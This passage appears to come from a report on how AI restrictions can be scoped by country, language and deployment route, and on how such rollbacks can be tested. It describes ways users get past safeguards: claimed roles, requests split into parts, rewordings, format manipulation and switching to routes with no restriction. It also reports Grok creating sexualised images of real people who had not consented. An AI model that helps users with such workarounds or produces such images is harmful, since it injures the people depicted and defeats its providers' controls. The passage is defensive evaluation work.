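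On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Every language came within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. The gap between languages is much smaller than Copilot's, possibly because it comes from the models' training and not from a separate filter, but the two tests also asked about different things.

The gap between languages depended on the subject. Against jailbreaks, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other compared with the best language. A provider therefore can't assume that English is always the safest language.

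The differences between English and Farsi answers can look small. Of 496 cases, 21 had an acceptable answer in English and an unacceptable one in Farsi. In one, a user asked what to do about a neighbour making unlicensed firearms. The English answer advised against direct contact and recommended reporting the activity, while the Farsi answer suggested talking to the neighbour. Most of the results come from a single run with few annotators per language, so they are only a rough guide.

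In the Cantonese tests, the Canadian annotator judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some of the prompts no longer asked for anything illegal. One concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", which expired in Canada on 1 January 2016, 50 years after the poet's death. In a country where copyright lasts 70 years after death, the same prompt would still describe an infringement. A provider that tests a restriction in several countries has to translate each prompt and also check it against local law.

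There seems to be no newer audit that counts election refusals across many languages. The closest successor, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), measures accuracy instead. It asked six chatbots practical questions about voting in ten US states, in English and Spanish, with the location set to the relevant state for both languages. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% in English to 82% in Spanish, and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 64% to 40%.

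The same chatbots rejected misleading claims about elections about as often in Spanish as in English. A model can therefore differ greatly between languages in one behaviour and hardly at all in another, even when both concern elections.

Training data may also carry restrictions that the provider never chose. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* describes a study by researchers at American universities, who found that US-built models can pick up foreign controls from non-English text that governments have influenced. When they asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy, it answered differently in Chinese than in English.

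### Why language is a poor substitute for location

If a model isn't told where the user is, it may treat the language of the prompt as a clue. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested this with 60 short prompts about laws and public services, such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression", none of which named a country. They gave the prompts to four US and three Chinese models, in English and Chinese, under three conditions: no system prompt, a request to be helpful, and an instruction to give only one answer. An annotator recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 responses used, without knowing which model had written it.

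| Models and condition | English prompt: US rules | English prompt: Chinese rules | Chinese prompt: US rules | Chinese prompt: Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, no system prompt | 29.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 42.9% |
| Chinese, no system prompt | 16.1% | 7.8% | 1.1% | 61.7% |
| American, one answer only | 69.6% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 58.8% |
| Chinese, one answer only | 81.1% | 0.6% | 5.6% | 46.1% |

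Most of the other responses compared several countries or stayed general. When the models had to give one answer, 74.5% of responses to English prompts used US rules and 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts used Chinese rules. All seven models shifted in the same direction. The language of the prompt mattered far more than the developer's location. When forced to give one answer to English prompts, the Chinese models almost never used Chinese rules.

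A second annotator agreed on 125 of 150 responses, which is enough agreement to support differences this large. Wang and Suresh don't claim that language alone causes the pattern, because translation can change the meaning slightly and providers may add hidden instructions.

If a restriction meant for people in China relied on language, it would wrongly cover a Chinese speaker in Vancouver and miss someone in Shanghai who writes in English. English is an especially poor clue to location because people use it in so many countries, yet the models mostly associated it with one.

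The prompts contained no information about location, so the audit can't show how the models behave when the serving layer supplies a correct country label. They would probably do much better with one. But a provider that uses a conditional instruction, such as "if the user is in Italy", should also test it in German and Arabic, because the language might make the model less likely to follow the label.

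Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask for the user's location or state which country its answer covers. This is sensible for a question about taxes, but it is a bad way to enforce a ban because somebody who wants the forbidden output can name another country.

### Stated roles and small changes in wording

Users often explain who they are and why they are asking. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More*, found that giving a good reason made models less willing to help. They tested four small models that a lawyer could run on a private computer, using harmless questions that look alarming, with 200 on each of five topics: violence, sex, harmful acts, unethical acts and illegal acts.

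In some trials, the question came after a sentence in which the user claimed to be legal counsel working for a national supreme court on an official case. This sentence was adapted from prompts that a real supreme court uses. In other trials, the user claimed to be a defence lawyer. In English, both claims increased refusals in three of the four models. Llama refused 1 of the 200 questions about sex without the supreme court claim and 15 with it. Apertus, a Swiss model, went from 4 refusals to 34 with the defence lawyer claim.

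The researchers then tried the court prefix in French and German. Each table entry is the total number of refusals across the five topics, out of 1,000 questions.

| Model | French, no prefix | French, court prefix | German, no prefix | German, court prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 165 | 461 | 160 | 521 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 62 | 125 | 40 | 74 |
| Apertus 8B | 14 | 250 | 19 | 31 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

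The difference between languages varies so much by model that a provider can't apply one model's result to another. Kucherenko and colleagues conclude that the effect is much weaker in German, which is clearly true of Apertus, whose refusals rose by 236 in French and only 12 in German. But Llama's refusals rose by more in German than in French, and Gemma's roughly doubled in both languages.

The team read Apertus's German answers by hand and confirmed that the model had complied. Their automatic count looks for typical refusal phrases and may miss indirect refusals. Since all the questions were harmless, the additional refusals are spillover. The experiment doesn't show whether a stated role also helps to block harmful requests.

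Users can also claim another role to get past restrictions, as they did with written access rules in the company experiments described earlier. With Gemma and Apertus, however, the claims of legal authority caused more refusals than a prefix telling the model that its restrictions no longer applied. A provider that writes a rule for one group has to test it with the roles those users are likely to mention.

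Changing one word can affect whether a filter blocks a question. Stanusch and colleagues asked Copilot questions that differed only in their election terms. In Dutch, Copilot's filter blocked 39% of the versions with European terms and 74% of those with American ones. In the French part of the institutes' tests, both models handled over 90% of attacks that hid a forbidden word in fragments, but only about 20% of those that manipulated the format of the answer.

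Answers vary somewhat even when the language, wording and conversation history stay the same. The campaign group Liberties reports on a study of Hungary's 2026 election. Researchers gave ChatGPT and Gemini a fixed set of beliefs and asked which party suited them best. One version of the question asked for a single party and the other for percentage matches, and each was repeated ten times. The answers were unstable and often named the wrong party.

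### Long conversations, memory and outside text

Long conversations give users more chances to steer the model. In May and June 2026, Steel, Owen and Bridgman tried to get harmful content from four popular chatbots over sustained conversations, and about one in three attempts succeeded (*Online Harms AI Audit*, 2026). Gemini supplied harmful content, Claude refused every version of the request, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation at the start, and ChatGPT fell in between.

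A user can also split a forbidden request into parts that look acceptable. Suppose a provider bans election recommendations. The user first asks which policies would help a small shop, then which candidates support each one, and finally who appears most often in the list. The last message is a counting task, but the answer amounts to a recommendation. A filter that reads one message at a time would probably miss it.

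Old conversations create a similar problem. If a chatbot ranked the candidates last week and the user reopens that conversation after the ban, the model still reads the ranking and may continue in the same way, much as DeepSeek R1 did after researchers wrote the opening words of its reasoning. A provider could start a fresh conversation for the covered group or filter the old text, but users would lose some of their earlier work.

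Stored notes about a user can also turn a switched-off behaviour back on, and a note about a former home could contradict the country label. Deleting all of a user's notes would remove harmless preferences too, so the provider would have to find the ones that cause these problems.

Election audits rarely capture the effect of conversation history. De la Fuente and colleagues sent each question without any earlier conversation, and they warn that stored preferences and past chats shape what real users see. For Meta's chatbot, they used a reset command between questions but couldn't be sure that it cleared everything. Their results describe what a new user sees more accurately than what a long-time user sees.

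Search tools bring in text that neither the user nor the provider wrote. During tests in Brazil in May 2026, Meta AI cited posts on Instagram and Facebook in its answers about candidates, and Perplexity cited the betting site Polymarket. A model that would not rank candidates itself may still copy a ranking from a web page. This can happen even when the user's question is innocent, so the provider needs to check the finished answer as well as the request.

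### A ban on election advice

The Brazilian tests concerned a real ban, which Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) issued in March 2026. It bars AI providers from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates, even when a user asks them to. It also covers opinions and any direct or indirect favouring of a candidate. AFP (2026) found weeks later that ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini were still ranking candidates, and noted that the rule sets no specific penalties. In July, the TSE issued *Portaria nº 463, de 27 de julho de 2026* (2026), which regulates the plans that providers, including generative AI providers, must draw up to comply with the election rules.

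The Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) tested seven chatbots before and after the ban. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) covers the first round, in March. The researchers opened a new free account with each service and started a new conversation for every question, such as "Who should I vote for?" or "Who is the best candidate for the economy?" On average, 66% of the answers ranked or prioritised candidates. In May, under the ban, the average was 78%.

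Some chatbots moved in the intended direction, with DeepSeek falling from 73% to 36% and Grok from 100% to 82%, but Claude rose from 17% to 55% and Meta AI from 0% to 100%. Meta AI was systematically blocking election questions in March, and Meta replaced its model in April, which may explain the rise. If so, an update that probably had nothing to do with elections removed the restriction. With only about a dozen questions per chatbot, one answer changes a result by eight or nine percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little.

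The figures also depend on what counts as a ranking. The court's four verbs are vague, and ITS Rio decided to count any ordering of candidates, whatever the criteria. In one answer, Claude declined to recommend anyone and then listed the candidates with their poll results. A strict regulator could call that list a ranking, though a provider could reasonably call it information. Blocking every election question would avoid the dispute, but voters would lose answers about registration deadlines and postal voting.

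Rules based on a user's location can also be ambiguous. An invented rule such as "no election advice for users in country A" could apply to everyone who is currently in A, to everyone who lives there, or to anyone who asks for advice about A's elections. The table shows what a provider would have to do under each reading.

| User and request | Rule covers people who are in A | Rule covers residents of A | Rule covers A's elections |
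|---|---|---|---|
| Resident at home in A, writing in a foreign language, asks about A's election | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| Resident of A travelling in B asks about A's election | Allow | Restrict | Restrict |
| Visitor from B staying in A asks about B's election | Restrict | Allow | Allow |
| Resident of B at home asks about A's election | Allow | Allow | Restrict |

Under all three readings, the rule restricts the resident who writes in a foreign language, but a filter like Copilot's could easily miss this user. The provider must apply the rule in every language its model can handle, including those that few people in A speak.

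If the rule covers people who are in A, residents regain the advice whenever they leave, and visitors lose it even for elections at home. If it covers residents of A, an IP address is not enough to identify them, and the rule leaves out citizens who live abroad and may still be entitled to vote.

If the rule covers A's elections, the provider needs a classifier that recognises questions about those elections in any language, but it doesn't need to know where users are. It also has to restrict students and journalists worldwide who have no vote in A. The clauses of the Brazilian ban that ITS Rio quotes mention candidates and parties but not the user's location, so this reading fits them most naturally.

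A narrower version would restrict advice about A's elections only for people who are in A or appear to live there. Visitors could still ask about their own elections, and most people abroad would be unaffected. The provider would have to judge correctly both whether the restriction covers the user and which election they are asking about, so it would need to test far more combinations of location, language and election.

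## Apps, cloud platforms and downloaded copies outside the restriction

Companies often offer one model through several routes: a website, a phone app, a social network, an interface for developers, and other companies' cloud platforms. Each route can have its own filters, instructions and location checks, so a restriction on one route doesn't apply to the others until the provider adds it there too. In January 2026 the social network X announced restrictions to stop its chatbot, Grok, from undressing people in pictures. The restrictions applied to Grok inside the network, but testers could still get similar pictures from Grok's own app and website.

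### How Grok came to undress people on X

Elon Musk's AI company xAI makes Grok and offers it on X, which he also owns. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that in late December 2025, people began using a new Grok feature to undress women and children in photos. They asked the Grok account on X to remove someone's clothes or put her in a bikini, and the account posted the result publicly.

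Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) cites the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who analysed the images the account posted over 24 hours in early January. She found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, or roughly 160,000 in the day.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report a total of at least 1.8 million publicly shared sexualised images of women, based on separate estimates by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites the group's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

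X first restricted the feature by account type. On 9 January the Grok account began telling some users that only paying subscribers could currently generate and edit images. X later said this would help it hold abusers accountable, presumably because a subscription ties an account to a payment. But the account still generated images of people undressed for subscribers, and anyone could still make images on Grok's app and website, according to the Wired article *X Didn't Fix Grok's 'Undressing' Problem*.

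That weekend, Malaysia and Indonesia became the first countries to block Grok, according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026). They blocked the whole chatbot, including its harmless uses. Only the company that runs the model can switch off one behaviour and leave the rest available.

### The two restrictions of 14 January

On 14 January X announced a block on editing images and a separate geoblock on generating them. *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people* (Peters, 2026), an article for The Verge, reprints the statement.

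X said it had stopped all users, including subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. This block is not limited by country. X also limited all other image creation and editing through that account to subscribers.

The geoblock stops users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". It covers the Grok account and "Grok in X", the chatbot interface inside the social network.

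These restrictions leave a gap even within X. If someone in a country without such a law uploads a colleague's photo to Grok in X, neither restriction covers the request, going by X's wording. X mentions only the Grok account when it describes the editing block, and the geoblock doesn't apply in that country.

X didn't list the jurisdictions. TechSpot names the UK as one and reports that Grok answered such requests there with a short refusal. Earlier on 14 January, *Grok chatbot hosted on X platform said to be rejecting deepfake requests* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2026) reported that Grok on X had apparently stopped undressing people for users in the EU and the UK. Without a list, someone in Texas who gets a bikini picture from Grok can't tell whether the geoblock failed or X never meant to apply it there.

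X also announced nothing for Grok outside the social network. Matthews (2026) pointed out in The Washington Times that the post didn't mention the standalone Grok site. X didn't mention the phone app or xAI's developer interface either.

### What testers could still do

Journalists began testing Grok the same day. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports the results of the Associated Press's checks on the morning of 15 January. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, compares images from before and after X's changes. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a later test in which a reporter for The Verge uploaded photos of himself.

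| Route | What X announced | What testers found |
|---|---|---|
| Grok account, which posts in public on X | Editing block for all users; other image tools for subscribers only; geoblock on generation | People in minimal attire fell from about half of images to under 10% by 13–14 January (AI Forensics) |
| Grok in X | Geoblock on generation | Still undressed a man in the later test (Engadget) |
| "Edit image" button on X | Not named | Still open to free users on 15 January (Kurtenbach) |
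| Grok app | Not named | Made revealing images of a person for a free account on 14 January (Peters) |
| Grok website | Not named | Produced full nudity or sexual acts in January (AI Forensics); later undressed a man without requiring an account (Engadget) |

The fall on the Grok account is good evidence that X's measures had some effect, but it doesn't show which one worked, because X had limited the account to subscribers on 9 January and the account was already refusing some requests on the 13th. The figures are shares of all images, so if the account made fewer images overall once free users lost access, the number of people it undressed fell by more than the percentages suggest.

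TechSpot reports that The Verge's testers in the UK could still use free accounts to undress real women in images through X's own apps or website. The behaviour was therefore still available in a country where the geoblock applied, and on X as well as on the standalone app. The Associated Press established less. It confirmed that free users could still open the editing tool, and that the tool made images of people in bikinis for a free account in California, but Kurtenbach doesn't say whether those people were real.

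The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* describes a larger test by Reuters. Nine reporters in the US and the UK gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. In many prompts they added that the person pictured was vulnerable or hadn't consented.

Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%) on 14–16 January and with 29 of 43 (67%) on 27–28 January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same prompts. Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had changed anything between the two rounds, and with so few prompts the drop could be due to chance. The published totals combine the UK and the US, and separate rates would have given some idea of whether the geoblock made a difference.

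The early results of a partial restriction may overstate its lasting effect, because people can move to a route the restriction doesn't cover. In an invented example, users send 1,000 undressing requests a day, 700 to the Grok account and 300 to the app, and 40% succeed on each, producing 400 images. A filter that cuts the account's success rate to 2% reduces the total to 134 images, 14 from the account and 120 from the app. If half of the account's requests then move to the app, the account produces 7 images and the app 260, for a total of 267, about two thirds of the original number.

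The restriction on the account may still have prevented much of the harm, because the account had been posting the images publicly. Images made in the app start out private, although users can then upload them anywhere.

Blocking new images also does not remove existing ones. In June 2026, Wired found sexualised deepfakes of famous women still on Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. A provider has to find and delete such images separately.

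### When the person in the picture lives elsewhere

A geoblock on undressing requests checks where the user is, so it doesn't protect people in the blocked region from users elsewhere. For example, X says it blocks such images in the UK, but a man in a country without a law against them could ask Grok to undress a photo of a woman in Leeds. The geoblock would let his request through because of his location.

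X could hardly fix this by checking her location instead, because a photo seldom shows where its subject lives. X would have to identify her by her face and look up her address. Doing this would seriously invade the privacy of everyone in every uploaded photo.

X could hide the finished image from viewers in the UK, since it can estimate where they are. This might largely meet its duties there. Ofcom, the British media regulator, says the UK's Online Safety Act protects people in the UK and doesn't require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). But the woman's relatives and colleagues abroad could still see the picture, as could anyone in Leeds who was emailed a copy.

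For this behaviour, banning all users from editing photos of real people is much better than a geoblock, because the provider doesn't need to know where anyone lives. X chose such a ban for the Grok account. If X had applied it to every route, the man's location would not have mattered. Even so, someone has to notice the problem before the provider can impose a ban. In *Grok Restricts Undressing Features But Only Where It Is Deemed Illegal*, the British online-safety charity SWGfL welcomed any step that reduces harm but objected that protection had again come after the abuse.

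### Where the investigations stand

Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok after X's announcement, but other authorities kept investigating. California's attorney general sent X and xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, and his office told Reuters some weeks later that its investigation was "still very much underway".

Ofcom opened its case on 12 January. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) called X's measures a welcome development and said the investigation would continue. On 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom has gathered its evidence and is now deciding whether X broke the law. If it has reasonable grounds to think X did, it will send the company a provisional view and let it respond before making a final decision.

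The law can also treat the routes differently. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), lists the service X as the subject. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, whether the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot depends on whether the chatbot lets users interact, offers search or produces pornography, and many chatbots fall partly or entirely outside the Act.

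In October, nine months after X's announcement, Ofcom reported that xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, had stopped UK users of the standalone Grok service from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content (CNA, *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*). This restriction may be narrower than the January one, since a picture of a colleague in a bikini can humiliate him without being pornographic.

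The European Commission announced its own investigation of X on 26 January and had not finished it by early December, when Vergnolle wrote about it. She examined how X and Grok fit together and found three variants of Grok. In her view, Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have covered it in the risk assessments that EU law requires. X doesn't mention Grok as a risk in any of the three annual reports it has published. A company that has never listed the places where its model runs can easily miss one when it has to restrict them at short notice.

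### Developers, resellers and other companies' clouds

Outside developers who use a model through its API usually write their own system prompt, so a rule the provider added to its chat app's system prompt won't apply. The provider may also misjudge where users are. If a company in Jakarta runs its app on a server in Virginia, the provider receives every request from Virginia, even though the users are in Indonesia.

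To restrict people who use the model through another company's app, the provider has to rely on the app's developer to pass on each user's country or enforce the restriction. If the developer buys access from a reseller, the provider may not know the app exists.

A safety classifier run alongside the model covers more routes because it checks the text or image wherever the request came from. The provider can apply it to all API traffic without knowing which country users are in. But unless customers supply reliable information about their users, the classifier blocks the behaviour for all API users, including people outside the covered group.

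Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer other firms' models to their cloud customers, and changes may reach their platforms later than the provider's own services. When Anthropic announced the return of Claude Fable 5, it had a date for its own products but none yet for the three cloud platforms. A delay in restoring a model is only inconvenient, but a delay in withdrawing a behaviour lets people keep using it on the slower platform.

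Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives unusually exact dates for changes on different platforms. In August and September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic then offered Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

| Fault | Anthropic's own service | Amazon Bedrock | Google Vertex AI | When Anthropic corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
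| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August, 16% in the worst hour | At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests | Under 0.0004% of requests | By 16 September on its own service and Vertex AI, by 18 September on Bedrock |
| A wrong setting put stray characters, such as Thai letters, into English answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from 25 August | Unaffected | Unaffected | 2 September |
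| A compiler bug disturbed the choice of the next word | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests | Unaffected | Unaffected | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

Anthropic deployed its fix for the misdirected requests on 4 September, then took 12 days to finish the rollout on its own service and Vertex AI, and 14 days on Bedrock. The misdirected requests only lowered the quality of answers, so Anthropic had less reason to hurry than it would with a dangerous behaviour. It has acted faster, suspending Fable 5 within hours in 2026. Still, a provider that promises a rollback within a day should say which platforms the promise covers.

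The platforms differ partly because of their hardware. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs, and has to optimise the software for each. It aims for the same answer quality on every platform, but the compiler bug came from Google's chips and didn't affect the outside platforms. The differences also delayed the diagnosis, because users on different platforms reported different symptoms at different rates, which at first looked like random variation to Anthropic.

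Average rates don't show how unevenly a fault can affect people. Anthropic's routing tends to keep a user on the same server, so someone whose first request went to the wrong one would probably get bad answers to the next few as well. During this period, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If a scoped rollback failed in the same way on one group of servers, a few users could see the behaviour return for a whole conversation while the overall leakage rate stayed low.

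Engineers exposed the compiler bug when they removed an old workaround that had been hiding it. They believed they had already fixed the underlying problem. A provider that undoes a change on one platform can't assume that doing the same on another is safe.

### Downloaded weights

Once a company has published a model's weights, requests to the downloaded copies never reach its servers, so it can't check users' locations or filter answers. The company can take down the download page or publish a corrected version, but people who have the old version can keep using it and pass it on.

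Geoblocking the download page doesn't help much, because one person outside the region can download the weights and share them with people inside it. Every copy works as well as the original. A restriction trained into the weights, like DeepSeek R1's, stays in every copy, whatever country it is used in, until somebody trains it away.

Many people use published models through hosting companies, because large models need expensive hardware. A hosting company can use its own serving layer to geoblock a model or filter its answers for one country. But each host has to do this separately, and the model's developer may have no contract with any host. Users can also move to a host that hasn't added the restriction.

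Some developers exclude a region in the licence instead. Meta did this in September 2024 for the Llama 3.2 models that can interpret images. Its terms withhold the licence from individuals who live in the EU and from companies whose main place of business is there. The restriction doesn't apply to end users of products built on the models, so a Paris resident may use an American company's app that contains Llama but may not run the model herself.

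Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo, a video generator released in December 2024, forbids using the model or its output in the EU, the UK or South Korea. The restriction depends on the place of use, so a firm from Singapore would breach the licence by showing a generated clip in London.

Both licences set only a legal limit, because the model runs just as well in Paris or Seoul as anywhere else. A large company will probably obey the terms, since its lawyers read them and it could lose a lot in court. Someone who wants to make a fake nude image of a classmate on a home computer probably won't read them, and the developer is unlikely to find out.

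Regulators can still pressure the companies that help people find such tools. When the EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes of real people took effect in December 2026, the European Commission asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta how they were protecting users, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. Removing an app from an app store in one country makes the tool harder to get for people who can't install a model themselves, but it doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

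## Testing that the behaviour is off inside the group and unchanged outside it

A single forbidden picture generated for an account in the covered group shows that a rollback is incomplete. Showing that a rollback works takes far more effort, because testers must send thousands of requests, find few or no failures, and check that people outside the group still get the same answers as before.

### Comparing two groups before and after

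In the full test, a tester sends the same requests from an account inside the covered group and from one outside it, before and after the change. The tester repeats this on every route to the model, such as the website, the phone app and the API, and in every main language.

In an invented example, a tester uses one account inside the group and one outside it. Before the change, the behaviour appeared in 40% of relevant requests from both accounts. Afterwards, it appears in 2% of those from the account inside the group and 36% of those from the account outside it.

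| Comparison | Result in the example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered account, before and after | 40% to 2% | The behaviour became rarer inside the group | A general update might have caused the fall |
| Uncovered account, before and after | 40% to 36% | Something changed outside the group | The cause may be spillover or an unrelated update |
| Both accounts before the change | 40% and 40% | The accounts started from the same rate | Nothing yet about the rollback |
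| Both accounts after the change | 2% and 36% | The service treats the accounts differently | The difference may be older than the rollback |

The comparisons are most useful together because, as in the study of Italy's ChatGPT block, the tester can subtract the change outside the group from the change inside it. The rate fell by 38 points inside and 4 points outside, so 34 points of the fall are specific to the group.

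The tester needs three kinds of request: those the rollback should stop, harmless ones that resemble them, and unrelated ones. For a ban on undressing edits, the harmless lookalikes might include retouching a swimwear catalogue. Without these lookalikes, a provider could pass the test by switching off all image editing.

The two test accounts should differ only in whether they belong to the group. If the covered account writes in Italian and the other in Portuguese, the tester can't tell whether country or language caused a difference, so both accounts should send the prompts in both languages. Literal translation isn't enough. In the ten-language test by government institutes, Vij and colleagues found that leaving English names in a translated prompt mixed two languages and made the safety test less effective.

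Graders shouldn't know which account an answer came from. Wang and Suresh hid the models' names, shuffled the answers and gave their second annotator some from each of the 42 combinations of model, language and system prompt. Someone testing a scoped rollback could do the same with accounts and routes.

Outsiders will often lack "before" results, because they can't collect them once the provider has changed the service. Reuters, for example, began testing Grok on the day X announced its restrictions, so it had no earlier rate for comparison. A provider can restart an old version and test it privately, but outside groups would have to collect answers routinely, before they know which behaviour will cause trouble.

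### How many clean tests are enough

No number of tests can prove that a behaviour never appears, but a run without failures does limit how common it can be. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly

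p = 3 / n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate is unlikely to be above 0.1%. At that rate, a service that receives a million such requests could still produce up to 1,000 forbidden outputs. A single failure in those tests would raise this upper limit to about 0.16%.

The bound applies only to the mix of requests in the test. Ten languages, four routes and three account types make 120 combinations, so 3,000 requests spread evenly give each one 25. If all 25 pass, the failure rate for that combination could still be as high as 11%. The test could therefore miss behaviour that is common for free users of the app who write in Greek. To get the 0.1% bound for every combination, the tester needs 120 × 3,000 = 360,000 requests. Even then, if every combination failed at a rate of exactly 0.1%, about six of the 120 would pass every test by chance.

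Grading 360,000 answers would take a person 3,000 hours at 30 seconds each, so testers use another AI model for most of the grading. Vij and colleagues found this promising as a baseline, but concluded that people still have to check the subtle cases. If the grader misses a fifth of the forbidden outputs, the upper bound on their true rate after 3,000 apparently clean tests rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

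A tester with less money could settle for a bound of 1% in each combination, which takes 300 tests each and 36,000 in all. This would still catch failures like that of Copilot's election filter, which left most of the Greek questions unblocked. The tester could spend the rest of the budget on the combinations where a failure seems most likely or would do most harm.

### Repeating and rewording the same request

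The calculation assumes that each test is an independent draw from the requests users will send. Sending one prompt 3,000 times reveals a lot about that prompt but little about any other. Some failures appear only when a prompt is repeated, so a test that sends 3,000 different prompts once each can miss them.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly harmful requests to each of five small open models, without any trick to get around the models' safeguards. When they took only the most likely answer to each request, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For OLMo 3 7B, the best of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

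Rewording mattered even more. The researchers had another model write 25 paraphrases of nearly every request, with much the same meaning and no added tricks. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4 would answer the original harmfully about once in a million attempts, and the worst of the 25 paraphrases 19% of the time. That isn't the typical effect of a paraphrase, but a user who keeps rewording a request is also searching for the wording that works best.

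Counting such rare failures directly takes a huge number of samples. Angell and colleagues reduce it with importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, draw answers from this unsafe copy, and correct for the alteration:

estimated rate = (1/k) Σ h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here *k* is the number of answers, *h(x)* is 1 if answer *x* is harmful and 0 otherwise, *p(x)* is the probability that the real model gives that answer, and *q(x)* is the probability that the unsafe copy gives it. If the real model would give a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the copy gives it once in ten, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

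The method requires the model's weights, so an outside tester can't use it on a closed service such as Grok. A provider could use it after a rollback and count only the harmful answers that its filter would let through.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, go a step further and predict failures at a scale nobody has tested. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic. Their method starts with each query's elicitation probability, the chance *p* that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. They turn it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities. Among the riskiest queries, the scores then follow a nearly straight line:

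log(share of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of *n* queries after release, they set the share to 1/*n* and solve for ψ. They can thus use a test of 1,000 queries to estimate the worst of 90,000.

The test used Claude models and requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. It was too low in 34%, which is the dangerous kind of error because it would falsely reassure a provider. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases.

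For a scoped rollback, a forecast like this would be most useful to a provider that has tested a restriction for a day and must decide whether to rely on it for a month. The provider could also monitor the highest elicitation probability after the change, since a rise would be a sign of trouble before any forbidden output appeared. Jones and colleagues suggest this kind of monitoring but did not test it.

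The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same source as later queries. Jones and colleagues point out that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model, which makes estimates from any random sample too optimistic. Suppose one wording gets past the restriction 20% of the time but occurs in only one of every 100,000 ordinary requests. A random test of 3,000 requests has a 3% chance of including it. Then somebody posts the wording on a forum, and soon 5% of relevant requests use it. The failure rate from this wording alone is 5% × 20% = 1%, ten times the bound from the clean test, even though the provider has changed nothing.

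A tester should also pay skilled people to attack the restriction, because a random sample with no failures is weak evidence that it will withstand them. The tester should report their results separately, since their success rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would get past the restriction.

### Showing that nothing changed outside the group

Outside the group, the tester has to compare two rates that are both above zero. One example is the share of harmless photo edits the service refuses. The usual formula for the number of tests in each arm, meaning before and after the change, is

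n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

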